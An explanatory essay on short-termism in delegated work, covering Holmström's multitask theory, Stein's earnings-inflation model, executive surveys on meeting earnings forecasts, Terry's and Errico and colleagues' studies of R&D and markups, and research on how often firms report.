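# Short-termism in delegated work: company managers, fund managers and AI assistants

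## What short-termism is and why a rational agent may choose it

Short-termism means giving up a larger long-run benefit for a smaller early one while working on someone else's behalf. The finance literature also calls it myopia. The most familiar complaint is about managers of publicly traded companies, who may put off research or skimp on customer service to make this quarter's profit look better. But it can happen wherever one party works for another and the full results take years to come in.

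Economists call the person or group who wants work done the principal, and whoever does it the agent. Shareholders are the principal of a chief executive, and savers are the principal of a fund manager. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström (2016) gives two more examples of agents, the lawyer who serves a client and the doctor who treats a patient. When a person asks an AI assistant a question, the person is the principal and the assistant is the agent.

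In the standard model, the principal cannot see what the agent does and must base pay on a result, x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is luck. Delay makes this harder because some of the evidence about e arrives long after the agent has acted. In Holmström's theory, the reward should depend on late information if it adds evidence about what the agent did. But principals often pay, promote and dismiss agents based on what they can see now. This gives agents a short horizon, meaning that only results in the near future affect their reward.

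### Two projects

Suppose a company can fund only one of two projects, each costing 100 today. The quick project returns 121 after one year. The slow project returns nothing for four years and then 210 at the end of the fifth. Money that comes later is worth less, so comparing the projects requires a discount rate, the yearly return that shareholders could earn elsewhere at similar risk. At 10 percent, the 121 is worth 110 today and the 210 is worth about 130. Subtracting the cost of 100 gives a net present value of 10 for the quick project and about 30 for the slow one.

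Shareholders should want the slow project. But if the board reviews the manager after eighteen months, the quick project will have visibly earned 21, while the slow one will show only spending and expected returns. A manager who picks the quick project for that reason gets a good review but costs the shareholders 20.

Choosing the quick project can also be sound. If the shareholders' discount rate is 20 percent, the same cash flows give the quick project a net present value of just under 1 and the slow one about minus 16. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) states the usual principle of corporate finance, that managers should weigh early cash flows against late ones using the shareholders' discount rates. Short-termism is a departure from that rule that leaves the principal worse off.

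### What does not count as short-termism

Under this definition, a short horizon or a cut in investment is only a reason to suspect short-termism. To show short-termism, one must show that the principal was worse off as a result, which is much harder than showing that spending fell.

Agents sometimes lean towards the long term instead, since managers may like big, slow projects for their own sake. In Terry's (2022) model, managers get a private benefit from research spending, so they spend more on it than the company's owners want. Some short-term pressure then brings spending back towards what is best for the firm. Terry still concludes that the pressure lowers growth in the United States as a whole, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the firm that pays for it. Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, argues that long projects give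 managers more room to extract rents (pay or perks beyond what the job requires), so a short investment horizon maximises value for some firms. Edmans and colleagues therefore accept that a manager who cuts investment under pressure may be curbing earlier waste.

Whether favouring early profit counts as short-termism also depends on who the principal is. Hackbarth, Rivera and Wong, whose model is described in a VoxEU column, consider a company that has borrowed from bondholders. The shareholders get all of the gain from effort that raises profit now, but they share with the bondholders the gain from effort that makes the company grow. The shareholders can therefore benefit when the manager favours the present. In the model, distorted effort lowers the combined value of shares and debt by about 1 percent, and up to half of that loss comes from the tilt towards early profit. The bondholders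 bear the loss. If the shareholders are the principal, this is not short-termism in the sense used here, though an outside observer would see the same behaviour. In the model, firms with poor growth prospects are also right to invest less for the long run, so a finding that long-term investors generally do better is little guide to what a struggling company should do.

People also use "short-termism" more broadly in public debate, to describe pollution and the mistreatment of workers. In *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, the law professor Mark Roe (2022) argues that most of this is a different problem. A company that pollutes keeps the profit while other people bear the harm, and this can happen even if the company plans thirty years ahead, so giving its managers a longer horizon would not stop the pollution. Roe reserves the term for markets that discount long-term results too heavily,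 and notes that the evidence on how much this matters is divided.

### How early results reach the agent

An agent has reason to choose the quick project against the principal's interest only if the agent's own fortunes depend on early results. They do when a bonus is based on this year's sales or profit. They also do when a board or client decides whether to keep the agent before the slow project has had time to produce returns. Fund managers know this risk well. Company managers may also depend on the current share price, either because they will soon sell shares in their own company or because they fear that a low price will invite a takeover.

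An agent can act this way without being impatient or confused. The manager in the example may know exactly what each project is worth. In an early formal account, Narayanan (1985) showed that managers whose decisions are partly hidden may take quick profits against the shareholders' interest to build a reputation sooner and raise their wages. This temptation is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and in riskier firms.

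### Paying for what one can measure

Besides coming sooner, early results have the advantage over late ones that someone can count them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) examines how a strong reward for countable results affects the rest of an agent's work.

Older theory was about how to make an agent work harder at a single task, but Holmström and Milgrom modelled an agent with several. Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. The opponents thought a plain salary would be better than a bonus based on so narrow a measure.

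In the model, the opponents are right under stated conditions. Suppose an owner hires a builder to renovate a house, and can measure whether the job is finished on time but not whether the builder is careful, courteous and generous with good advice. The builder finds 40 hours of work a week agreeable enough to do for a fixed fee, and does not mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. On a fixed fee, the owner can ask for 30 hours of care and 10 of speed, and the builder has no reason to refuse. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing early, each hour moved from care to speed earns the builder more money and takes no extra effort, so the builder moves them all. The bonus might raise the total to 45 hours, but care would still fall to zero. If a careless job is worthless to the owner, the best contract in the model (among those that pay a fixed sum plus a set rate for the measured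 result) has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

How strongly to reward a measured task depends largely on whether it competes with unmeasured tasks for the agent's time. If work on one makes the other easier, as practice in reading might make it easier to teach argument, rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one, and the case for a strong bonus improves. If the tasks compete, the reward should be weaker the more directly they compete and the harder the neglected task is to measure. A principal can therefore get more unmeasurable work done by paying less for the measured work that competes with it.

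Holmström and Milgrom apply the argument to choices between present and future gains. In one version of their model, the agent can spend effort on output for sale now or on the future value of an asset, such as a machine in good repair or customers who will come back. Output is easy to count, but the asset's value is so hard to judge that accountants mostly use its original cost. An employee who works with the firm's asset should therefore get weak rewards for output, since strong ones would lead to neglect of the asset. An agent who owns the asset can take strong rewards for output, and needs them to avoid favoring the asset at the expense of output. They cite fast-food chains around 1990, when McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchise holders paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept what remained, while the salaried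 managers of company-owned restaurants did nearly identical work but typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit.

The American bank Wells Fargo followed the opposite policy and was harmed by it. According to Holmström, the bank measured its branch managers' sales daily and kept tightening the targets, until some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The empty accounts brought in about $2.6 million of profit, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation a much larger loss. Most short-termism isn't fraud, as this was, but the branch managers had the same incentive as the agent in the model, because daily sales were easier to see than the bank's reputation.

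Holmström and Milgrom suggest that one solution is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to pay the two differently. They concede that some tasks cannot be separated. The choice between a quick and a slow project is an example, because its early and late results come from the same decision.

### Stein's model: inflated earnings without a fooled market

The share price ought to be an exception, because it is available today but is supposed to reflect the company's future. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that even a shareholder who plans to sell soon gains from an investment that pays off in many years, because the price can rise as soon as the market appreciates the investment. Many economists in the 1980s therefore dismissed the worry about stock-market pressure. They reasoned that if investors see through inflated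 profits, a manager who destroys value to inflate them will only push the price down. Michael Jensen, a leading theorist of corporate control, argued in 1986 that myopia would be a problem only where managers cared too little about the share price or misunderstood what moves it.

Jeremy Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed a flaw in this reasoning. Even when investors are fully rational and right about profits on average, managers will still give up good investments to inflate current profits. The more managers care about the share price, the worse this problem becomes. Bebchuk and Levit (2019), in *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?*, still called Stein's model the canonical one.

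In Stein's model, a company's earnings each year have a permanent part and a temporary part, and nobody can observe the two separately. Investors see only reported earnings, so a good year makes them somewhat more optimistic about all later years. The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms. For example, the company might sell an asset too early, spend less on looking after clients, or charge high prices now and lose market share later. The first few such moves cost little because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first, and each further one costs more. Investors cannot see these moves because spending on keeping customers happy looks much like any other running cost in the accounts.

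A two-period version, which simplifies Stein's, is enough to show how the trap closes. The company has true earnings n this year. The manager secretly adds an amount b, so the report reads n + b. Investors cannot see b, but they have a belief about it, b*, and they subtract that belief from the report. Today's price is then

P = P₀ + m·(n + b − b*),

in which m is the rise in price for each unit of reported earnings, and P₀ takes in everything else that investors know or expect. Inflating earnings by b destroys k·b²/2 of the company's long-run value V. The manager puts weight a on today's price and weight 1 − a on long-run value, and so wants to make a·P + (1 − a)·V as large as possible.

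Consider one more unit of inflation. It raises the price by m, which is worth a·m to the manager. It also destroys a further k·b of long-run value (the rate at which k·b²/2 grows), which costs the manager (1 − a)·k·b. The manager goes on inflating until the two are equal:

a·m = (1 − a)·k·b, and therefore b = a·m / ((1 − a)·k).

The manager's choice does not depend on the investors' belief b*. That belief is already fixed when the manager decides, and one more unit of reported earnings raises the price by m whatever b* is.

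With m = 2 and k = 0.5 the results are as follows.

| Weight on today's price (a) | Inflation (b) | Long-run value destroyed | Fall in price if the manager alone stops | Manager's net loss from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The loss grows much faster than the weight the manager puts on the price. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of two and a half, makes the loss sixteen times as large.

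Investors can do the same calculation. If they know roughly how much the manager cares about the share price, they know that a is 0.2 and expect the manager to inflate earnings by 1. When a company with true earnings of 10 reports 11, they subtract 1 and value it on earnings of 10. Nobody overpays for the shares, but the company is still worth 0.25 less than it could have been.

The manager would be worse off by stopping. Suppose the manager reports an honest 10. Investors cannot tell that it is honest, so they still subtract the usual 1 and value the company on earnings of 9. The price falls by 2, which at a weight of 0.2 lowers the manager's payoff by 0.4. The 0.25 of long-run value saved, at a weight of 0.8, adds back only 0.2, leaving the manager 0.2 worse off. Promising to report honestly does not help either. If investors believed the promise and stopped subtracting, the manager could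 add 1 to the report, gain 0.4 through the price and lose only 0.2 through long-run value. Investors are assumed to foresee this, so they would not believe the promise. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Some evidence suggests that investors do make the subtraction. *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, an early draft by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), found that share prices responded less to a given earnings result when more of the chief executive's shares and options were vesting that year, that is, becoming theirs to sell or exercise. Edmans and his colleagues interpret this as consistent with Stein's equilibrium, though the weaker response could have other causes.

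### How the full model differs

Stein's own model runs over an endless series of years. The weight on today's price is the fraction of their shares that managers sell each year, which he calls π. The response of the price comes from the investors' forecasting: if r is the discount rate and an extra unit of earnings today raises the forecast for every later year by α₀, the price rises by α₀/r. An m of 2 is what one gets if investors discount at 10 percent and treat a fifth of any surprise as lasting, since 0.2 a year for ever is worth 2 today. In equilibrium the manager inflates earnings up to the point at which

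c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + π·α₀/r],

in which c′(b) is what the last unit borrowed from next year costs next year.

If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r, and the manager gives up only projects that earn less than the discount rate, as shareholders would wish. If r is 10 percent, α₀ is 0.2 and managers sell only 5 percent of their shares each year, the right-hand side is about 1.27. The manager then turns down hidden one-year investments that return less than 27 percent, even though any return above 10 percent would benefit shareholders. This example is not an estimate for any real company, but it shows that even a small concern for today's price can lead a manager to reject good investments.

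The inflated hurdle also explains why a piece of evidence Jensen relied on does not count against short-termism. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment (outside the oil industry, in the study Stein discusses), and Jensen inferred that managers who want a high price have no reason to invest too little. But if managers accept only projects that clear 27 percent, the announcement of a new project is very good news, and the price should rise more than it would without short-termism.

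### The assumptions that carry the result

Stein's argument depends on the manager's action staying hidden. If investors could see b, they would value the company lower for it and the manager would gain nothing. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment ...*, kept the manager's concern for today's price but varied what investors could observe. The company invests too little when investors cannot observe how much it invests, and too much when they can observe the amount but not how productive it is, because they then take heavy spending as a sign of confidence. The same pressure can therefore lead a company to spend too little on staff training and too much on highly visible research.

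The argument also assumes that the manager cares about today's share price. Stein deliberately leaves the reason open. Managers might sell shares each year, have pay that follows the price, expect to issue new shares, or fear a takeover that would force them to sell at the current price. He cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which the American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and the Japanese ranked it last. He links the difference to Japanese companies' better protection from hostile bids. Piccolo objects that models of this kind take the tie between pay and price as given, although shareholders write the contracts and could loosen it. The objection is fair, and it raises the question of why a principal would choose a pay scheme that encourages short-termism.

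The pressure also depends on m, because managers have no reason to inflate earnings if investors learn nothing from them. Stein expects less pressure on a young biotechnology firm, whose current profits reveal little about a drug it has yet to develop, than on a mature business whose profits are a good guide to next year's. Better information about the distant future should also reduce the pressure. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022) collected companies' investment horizons from regulatory filings and found that firms with long projects invest more when investors' long-term forecasts are more informative, and that the effect is stronger where managers have more reason to care about the current share price.

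Stein's one company case shows how much a reporting rule can affect investment. Analog Devices, an American semiconductor maker, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had invested more than $28 million in over a dozen of them. As long as a stake stayed unchanged, the young firm's losses did not appear in Analog's profit figures. A 1985 change in accounting standards required Analog to include them, and over the next three years these expenses averaged 18 percent of profits. New investment by the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987. The case suggests that Analog had liked outside ventures partly because their losses did not appear in its profit figures. It does not show that Analog gave up on long-term investment, since spending on research inside the company grew quickly throughout.

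Stein concludes that managers have the least reason to cut the investments that a company's accounts record most accurately, such as plant and equipment, and that the investments they are most likely to cut barely appear in the accounts. This makes the theory harder to test.

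## Companies that just meet or just miss the earnings forecast

Research and development (R&D) is a long-term investment that outsiders can follow in a company's accounts, and it is easy to cut. US accounting rules require a company to subtract research spending from profit immediately, but let it spread the cost of equipment over the years of use. Spending $10 million on a machine that will last ten years lowers this year's profit by about $1 million, while spending $10 million on research lowers it by the full amount, even if the research will be useful for longer.

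For the companies that Terry (2023) studied in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, R&D averages about 60 percent of profit. At that ratio, cutting R&D by 5 percent raises profit by about 3 percent before tax. Managers can also make such cuts quickly, since American companies spent about 40 percent of their internal R&D budgets in 2008 on materials, specialised equipment and facilities, and the rest on staff.

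### How a forecast becomes a target

Stock analysts predict each listed company's profit, and the financial press compares the result with the median prediction, usually called the consensus or the earnings forecast. Companies help set this target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and about 81 percent said their company gave analysts at least some guidance. Most of the executives they interviewed steered analysts towards a number below the company's internal target, to make the company more likely to beat the forecast.

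According to the executives, missing the forecast by a cent or two matters because investors assume that any well-run company can find an extra cent somewhere, and so take a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One executive compared this to seeing a single cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. The explanation is close to Stein's model, in which investors expect some inflation of earnings and mark down a company that reports honestly.

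The executives also had career reasons to meet earnings targets. One interviewee said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." About 77 percent of the executives agreed that meeting the targets helps the management team's reputation, while only 40 percent agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses. Interviewees explained that bonuses often depend on internal targets, which are higher than the analysts' forecast.

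### What executives said they would do

Graham and colleagues ran the survey in late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. They emailed 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and received 267 replies, or 8.4 percent. Another 134 executives filled in a paper version at a conference in New York. The main results come from the 312 companies that the researchers could identify as publicly listed, which tended to be larger and more profitable than the average listed company. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives.

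The researchers asked executives what their own companies might do, within the accounting rules, if they might fall short of an earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 percent agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent that it might delay a new project "even if this entails a small sacrifice in value". Only 8 percent agreed that it might change its accounting assumptions. The answers about delaying projects are better evidence of short-termism than those about cutting spending, because a company that trims its advertising in a weak quarter may only be trimming waste.

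Another question concerned a project that returns 16 percent a year at a company whose capital costs 12 percent. Shareholders should want the project, but it would take 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share. Analysts forecast earnings of $1.90 per share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
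| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The average probability of going ahead with the project dropped by 21 percentage points when it would make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise meet. But the forecast can't be the whole explanation. A company already 50 cents short would miss it with or without the project, yet executives were least willing to go ahead in that case. Graham and colleagues had expected them to be more willing.

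Summaries of this survey question have tended to overstate the result. Graham and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a January 2005 draft that a majority of managers would avoid a worthwhile project if it meant missing the forecast, but the published abstract does not include this claim. Terry puts the share at almost half. In the survey, 34 percent of executives put the probability that they would pursue the project at 40 percent or less if it would cause a miss, though only 18 percent were certain that they would go ahead.

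The survey's most quoted figure is that 78 percent of executives would sacrifice long-term value. Graham and colleagues had asked how much value the executive's company would sacrifice "to avoid a bumpy earnings path", without mentioning forecasts. The answers were none (22 percent), small (52 percent), moderate (24 percent) and large (2 percent), and the 78 percent adds up the last three. Two-thirds of that group therefore chose "small", which each executive could interpret freely. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, told the public that the finding was about meeting earnings expectations. The two goals are related, since the executives interviewed tended to equate smooth earnings with avoiding bad surprises, but a company can have smooth earnings and still miss a forecast.

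These answers show that many executives knowingly make the trade and think it ordinary enough to admit. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, because people dislike admitting such things. The figures could instead be too high if executives were repeating a familiar complaint about the stock market. After Enron, executives may also have found it easier to admit to cutting research than to adjusting the accounts.

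The answers also do not establish that shareholders lose. Most of the executives thought they were choosing the lesser evil, because missing a target can cause turmoil in the markets for the company's shares and debt. If they are right, some of these sacrifices may be worth making. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), by the same researchers, claims that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the high-profile frauds of that period did. The survey question that produced the 78 percent figure cannot support that comparison, because its only options for the amount were "small", "moderate" and "large".

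### Bunching above the forecast

If nobody cared about the earnings forecast, about as many companies would narrowly miss it as narrowly meet it. In Terry's data from company accounts for 2003 to 2018, companies were about 1.8 times as likely to just meet the forecast as to just miss it. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, found a similar pattern from 1990 to 2019. About 6 percent of the yearly company results in their data beat the forecast by no more than 0.05 percent of the company's assets, and fewer than 2 percent fell short by that little.

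Economists call this pile-up bunching. It shows that companies respond to the forecast, but they might do so by persuading analysts to lower it or by booking a sale a little early, which may not harm the business. Terry therefore checked whether the companies just above the forecast had also invested less.

The main sample has about 11,000 yearly observations on some 1,500 American companies between 1990 and 2018. These companies carried out about half of all US research spending in 2018. For each company and year, Terry took the reported profit, subtracted the median forecast from the start of the year, and divided by the company's assets to get a forecast error, *fe*. The next step was a regression discontinuity, a comparison of cases just above and just below a threshold:

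X = α + β·fe + γ·fe·I + δ·I + ε,

where X is an outcome such as growth in R&D, and I is 1 if the company met the forecast and 0 if it did not. In effect, Terry fits one straight line to the companies that missed and another to those that met the forecast, giving most weight to the cases closest to zero. The number of interest is δ, the jump between the two lines at zero. For the investment outcomes, Terry first removes each company's own average and the average for each year, so a company that always invests heavily does not distort the result.

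| Outcome | Companies that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in R&D | 4.4 points lower | 1.6 |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending, including advertising | 3.5 points lower | 1.0 |
| Growth in spending on plant and equipment | 2.0 points lower | 1.5 |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 percent lower | 7.2 |
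| Pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6 percent higher | 1.7 |
| Chance that they leave within the following year | 2.8 points lower | 0.8 |

As a rough guide, chance can easily produce a gap smaller than twice its standard error. The gap for plant and equipment is that small, but the gaps for research and advertising are larger. This is what one would expect if managers cut the spending that immediately lowers profit.

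Managers also have personal reasons to want to meet the forecast. About 12 percent of these executives leave in an average year, so a 2.8-point difference in departure rates between companies that just miss and those that just meet it is large. However, the figures on pay and departures use forecasts made one quarter ahead, while those on research and patents use forecasts made a year ahead. Together, the results don't show that the managers who cut research were the same ones who kept their jobs.

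The 23 percent gap in patents looks too large for the cut in research to explain. In Terry's estimated model, spending 1 percent less on research lowers innovation by about 0.4 percent, so a 4.4 percent cut should lower it by about 2 percent. Terry also weighted patents by how often later patents cite them, and by how much the company's share price rose when it received them. Both measures were lower at companies that just met the forecast, but neither gap reached twice its standard error.

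### Why the gaps are not causal estimates

Terry warns that none of these gaps is "the effect of meeting a profit target". A regression discontinuity can measure a causal effect when the cases near the threshold can't control which side they land on. But managers have some control over whether their company meets the forecast, and Terry is trying to detect their use of it. Research growth is lower just above the threshold because some companies got there by cutting research.

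Companies that just meet the forecast may also differ in other ways from those that just miss it. In Terry's model, stronger companies have larger research budgets and can more easily find something to cut, so more of them narrowly meet the forecast. That could help explain why shares in companies that just meet it do better after the announcement, and perhaps why their managers do better too.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how much the pressure harms a country's economy, so the gaps can't simply be added up to find the total. If managers can predict the year's profit almost exactly, only those heading for a narrow miss need to cut, and companies just above the forecast then differ sharply from those just below it. If managers are less sure, many cut a little as a precaution, and some miss anyway. The gap shrinks because companies on both sides have cut, yet in Terry's simulations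 the total damage to growth is larger.

### Why a board might want the pressure

To estimate that cost, Terry built a model of the whole economy. Stein's model doesn't explain why shareholders would tolerate a system that makes managers cut good research, so Terry starts with that question. Terry's answer, mentioned earlier, is that managers tend to overspend on research because it brings them prestige and a bigger company to run.

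Let W be research spending and B(W) the future profit it brings to the company, in today's money. Shareholders want B(W) − W to be as large as possible, so spending should rise until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, or B′(W) = 1. The manager also gets a private benefit φ from each dollar spent, and pays a penalty θ if profit falls below the forecast. If one more dollar of research raises the chance of a miss by f, the manager stops where

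B′(W) = 1 − φ + θ·f.

The private benefit encourages the manager to spend too much on research, and the penalty for missing the forecast encourages spending too little. When θ·f equals φ, the two effects cancel out and the manager chooses what shareholders would have chosen. Analysts know this and forecast accordingly. The board can impose the penalty without judging any research project itself, either by writing it into the manager's pay or by declining to shield the manager from outside pressure.

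As an invented example, suppose B(W) is 20 times the square root of W. Shareholders would want to spend 100 on research, which brings in 200 and leaves a gain of 100. A manager who gets a private benefit of 9 cents per dollar spent would spend about 121, and the gain would fall to 99. If each extra unit of research spending raises the chance of missing the forecast by one percentage point, a 9-unit penalty on the manager for missing it brings spending back to 100.

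The full model includes many different companies, whose managers can adjust the accounts as well as the research budget. Managers also know in advance most of the random noise in the year's profit, which analysts don't. A manager who sees a narrow miss coming can cut research just enough to avoid it. Because such cuts depend on accounting luck and have little to do with which research is worth doing, boards in the full model set a weaker penalty. Terry estimates that managers perceive research as about 9 percent cheaper than it is, and that short-term pressure raises that perceived cost by only about 2.4 percent.

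Terry estimated the model by choosing values for seven unknown quantities that made simulated companies resemble about 2,500 real ones on twelve statistics. The simulated companies bunch above the forecast about as much as real ones do, but their research follows their sales much more closely than real companies' research does. Terry then removed the penalty and compared the two economies. Without short-term pressure, the average company would be worth about 1.25 percent, or $189 million, less (the median loss is $34 million). But economic growth would be about 0.05 percentage points a year higher than the assumed 2 percent, and people would be as well off as if they could consume about 1.1 percent more every year.

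### Good for shareholders, bad for the public

The pressure can help shareholders and harm the public because a company does not collect all the benefits of its research. Its discoveries make later discoveries cheaper for everyone, and its customers usually value a new product at more than its price. In the invented example, suppose the benefits to other people add 30 percent to B(W). The manager who spends more than is best for shareholders then creates a total gain for society of about 165, compared with 160 for the manager under pressure. Even the higher spending is still less than would be best for the public.

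Shareholders and the public are therefore different principals here, even when they are the same people. In Terry's model, a single household owns every company in the economy. Each board puts some pressure on its manager to meet the forecast because it looks after the value of its own company, so a shareholder of that company alone has no reason to complain. But the household would be better off if no board applied this pressure.

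The right policy depends on which principal one has in mind. Roe's distinction between short-termism and harm to outsiders applies here, because boards in this model would want to keep the pressure even if they planned a century ahead. Terry notes that the pressure probably increases the research subsidy needed to align companies' choices with the public interest. Terry also mentions changing the accounting rules so that companies spread the cost of research over several years, but warns that this might make accounts less informative and raise the cost of capital.

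### How much depends on the overspending

Nobody has observed the private benefit φ. Terry infers it from the bunching and from how research spending moves with profits and sales, assuming that boards choose the pressure that is best for shareholders. In the model, if managers did not overspend, boards would choose no pressure and there would be no bunching. Any bunching in the data therefore counts as evidence of overspending. Terry cites earlier work on managers who overinvest, but the examples are capital and takeovers rather than research.

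Stein's model could also explain the bunching. In it, managers have no taste for excess research, and the pressure comes from stock market investors who cannot see what the managers are doing. Terry accepts that some of the pressure may come from this. We can see what would change by keeping the penalty in the invented example the same and varying only the managers' taste for research.

| | Research spending | Gain to shareholders | Gain to society |
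|---|---|---|---|
| Manager likes to overspend, no pressure | 121 | 99.0 | 165.0 |
| Manager likes to overspend, with pressure | 100 | 100.0 | 160.0 |
| Manager does not overspend, no pressure | 100 | 100.0 | 160.0 |
| Manager does not overspend, with pressure | 84 | 99.3 | 154.4 |

Pressure raises the gain to shareholders from 99 to 100 if managers overspend, but lowers it from 100 to 99.3 if they do not. Society loses between 5 and 6 in both cases. So the finding that pressure is good for shareholders depends heavily on managers overspending, while the finding that it is bad for the public depends only on research benefiting outsiders and pressure reducing that research.

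In Terry's twelve variations of the model, short-term pressure raises company value by 0.4 to 1.7 percent, lowers welfare by 0.4 to 1.5 percent, and lowers growth by about 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points a year. In one variation, managers can cut their worst projects first. This roughly halves the effects, but some remain because companies with good projects have bigger budgets and so more to cut. All twelve variations assume that managers of listed companies like to overspend, so they don't test whether this is true.

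### Raising prices to meet the forecast

A company about to miss the forecast can also raise its prices. Low prices are a kind of investment if they win customers who stay for years, and a manager can give up some of those future customers to increase this year's profit. Stein gave this as an example of borrowing from future earnings.

Errico and colleagues made the same kind of comparison as Terry, using annual data on about 2,200 American companies. They studied the markup, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit, and estimated it from company accounts because they could not see the prices. Markups grew by 1.36 percentage points more (standard error 0.63) at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed. The companies that just met it may have raised list prices, offered fewer discounts or sold more of their most profitable products. Their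 chief executives also talked less favourably about customers on earnings calls two years later, though this result comes from a much smaller sample. Errico and colleagues, like Terry, treat these gaps as suggestive and not causal.

Their model follows Terry's, with customers in place of research. Managers enjoy running a company with many customers, so they set prices lower than shareholders would like, and pressure to meet the forecast pushes prices back up. In the August 2025 draft, the pressure raises the average company's markup by 0.2 percent and its annual profit by 1.2 percent. Consumers pay slightly higher prices, but the extra profit comes back to them as income, and on balance they consume 0.07 percent more each year.

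The effect on consumers is much less certain than the gap in markups. The first draft, *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism* (2023), also found faster markup growth at companies that just met the forecast (by 0.8 points, in quarterly data), but its model implied that short-term pressure raised markups by 8 percent and lowered consumers' welfare by 4 percent. Two years later, a rebuilt model implied a small welfare gain instead. In the newer model, a loss is more likely where customers are quicker to switch to a rival over price. The gain also depends on the assumption that households are identical and all share in the profits. A customer who owns no shares would pay the higher prices without receiving the extra income.

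## Reporting results more or less often

If quarterly profit figures tempt managers to cut research or put off good projects, companies could publish them less often. The consumer goods company Unilever stopped issuing quarterly reports in 2009. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) quotes Unilever's chief executive, Paul Polman, as saying that managers there no longer debated whether to postpone a brand launch by a month or two to meet quarterly commitments. The European Union abolished its requirement for interim statements in 2013, and in May 2026 the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed letting companies file two reports a year instead of four.

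### What frequent reports deter

Gigler, Kanodia, Sapra and Venugopalan (2014), in *How Frequent Financial Reporting Can Cause Managerial Short-Termism*, extended Stein's work on managers who care about today's share price. In their model, frequent reports make the share price react sooner to a bad project, so managers start fewer projects with a negative net present value. But a report on a shorter period also captures less of what a slow project will eventually earn. Investors who see a low early profit cannot tell whether a good project is still young or the manager has chosen badly, so they mark the shares down. A manager who expects this, and minds it enough, will not start the slow project.

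A made-up example, much simpler than the model, shows how one report can have both effects. Suppose a manager enjoys launching new products and will sell all of their shares in June. Every launch lowers first-quarter profit by 4. A good launch eventually adds 30 to the company's value and a bad one subtracts 20, but they look the same in the first quarter. If the company reports every half-year, investors see no figures before the manager sells, so the manager loses nothing by launching every product, good or bad. If it reports every quarter, the first figures come out in May. Investors can't tell whether a launch or weak sales lowered the profit, so any launch would reduce the share price before the manager sells, and the manager launches nothing, good or bad.

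If eight out of ten possible products are good, launching them all would gain shareholders 200, and they miss that gain under quarterly reporting. If only two are good, launching them all would lose 100, which quarterly reporting prevents. Shareholders do equally well under either reporting frequency when four out of ten are good. The better frequency therefore depends on what managers would do if nobody could check on them for a while, and so does Terry's estimate of the gain to shareholders.

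Frequent reports might also help long-term investment by making shares less risky to hold. Investors who know more about a company may accept a lower return on its shares, which would make more projects worth funding. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

### American companies from 1950 to 1970

Every listed American company must now report quarterly, so researchers can't compare these companies with others that report less often. Kraft and colleagues instead studied a period when companies changed frequency at different times. The SEC began requiring annual reports in the mid-1930s, half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly reports in 1970, but some stock exchanges acted earlier. In 1929 the New York Stock Exchange asked its companies to commit to quarterly reports, and about 90 percent of its active domestic companies were reporting quarterly before the SEC's 1955 rule.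 The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges did not push for quarterly reports until 1962.

This uneven timing made a difference-in-differences comparison possible. Kraft and colleagues took the change in investment at companies that had to report more often and subtracted the change over the same years at companies whose reporting frequency stayed the same. In an invented example, if investment fell from 10 to 8 percent of assets in the first group and from 10 to 9.5 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.5 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups, such as a recession, but not of something that hit only the first group when its reporting changed. Kraft and colleagues think this unlikely, because regulators and exchanges chose the dates. Investment in the two groups had also moved together beforehand, and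 the result held when they controlled for events specific to one industry or state in a given year.

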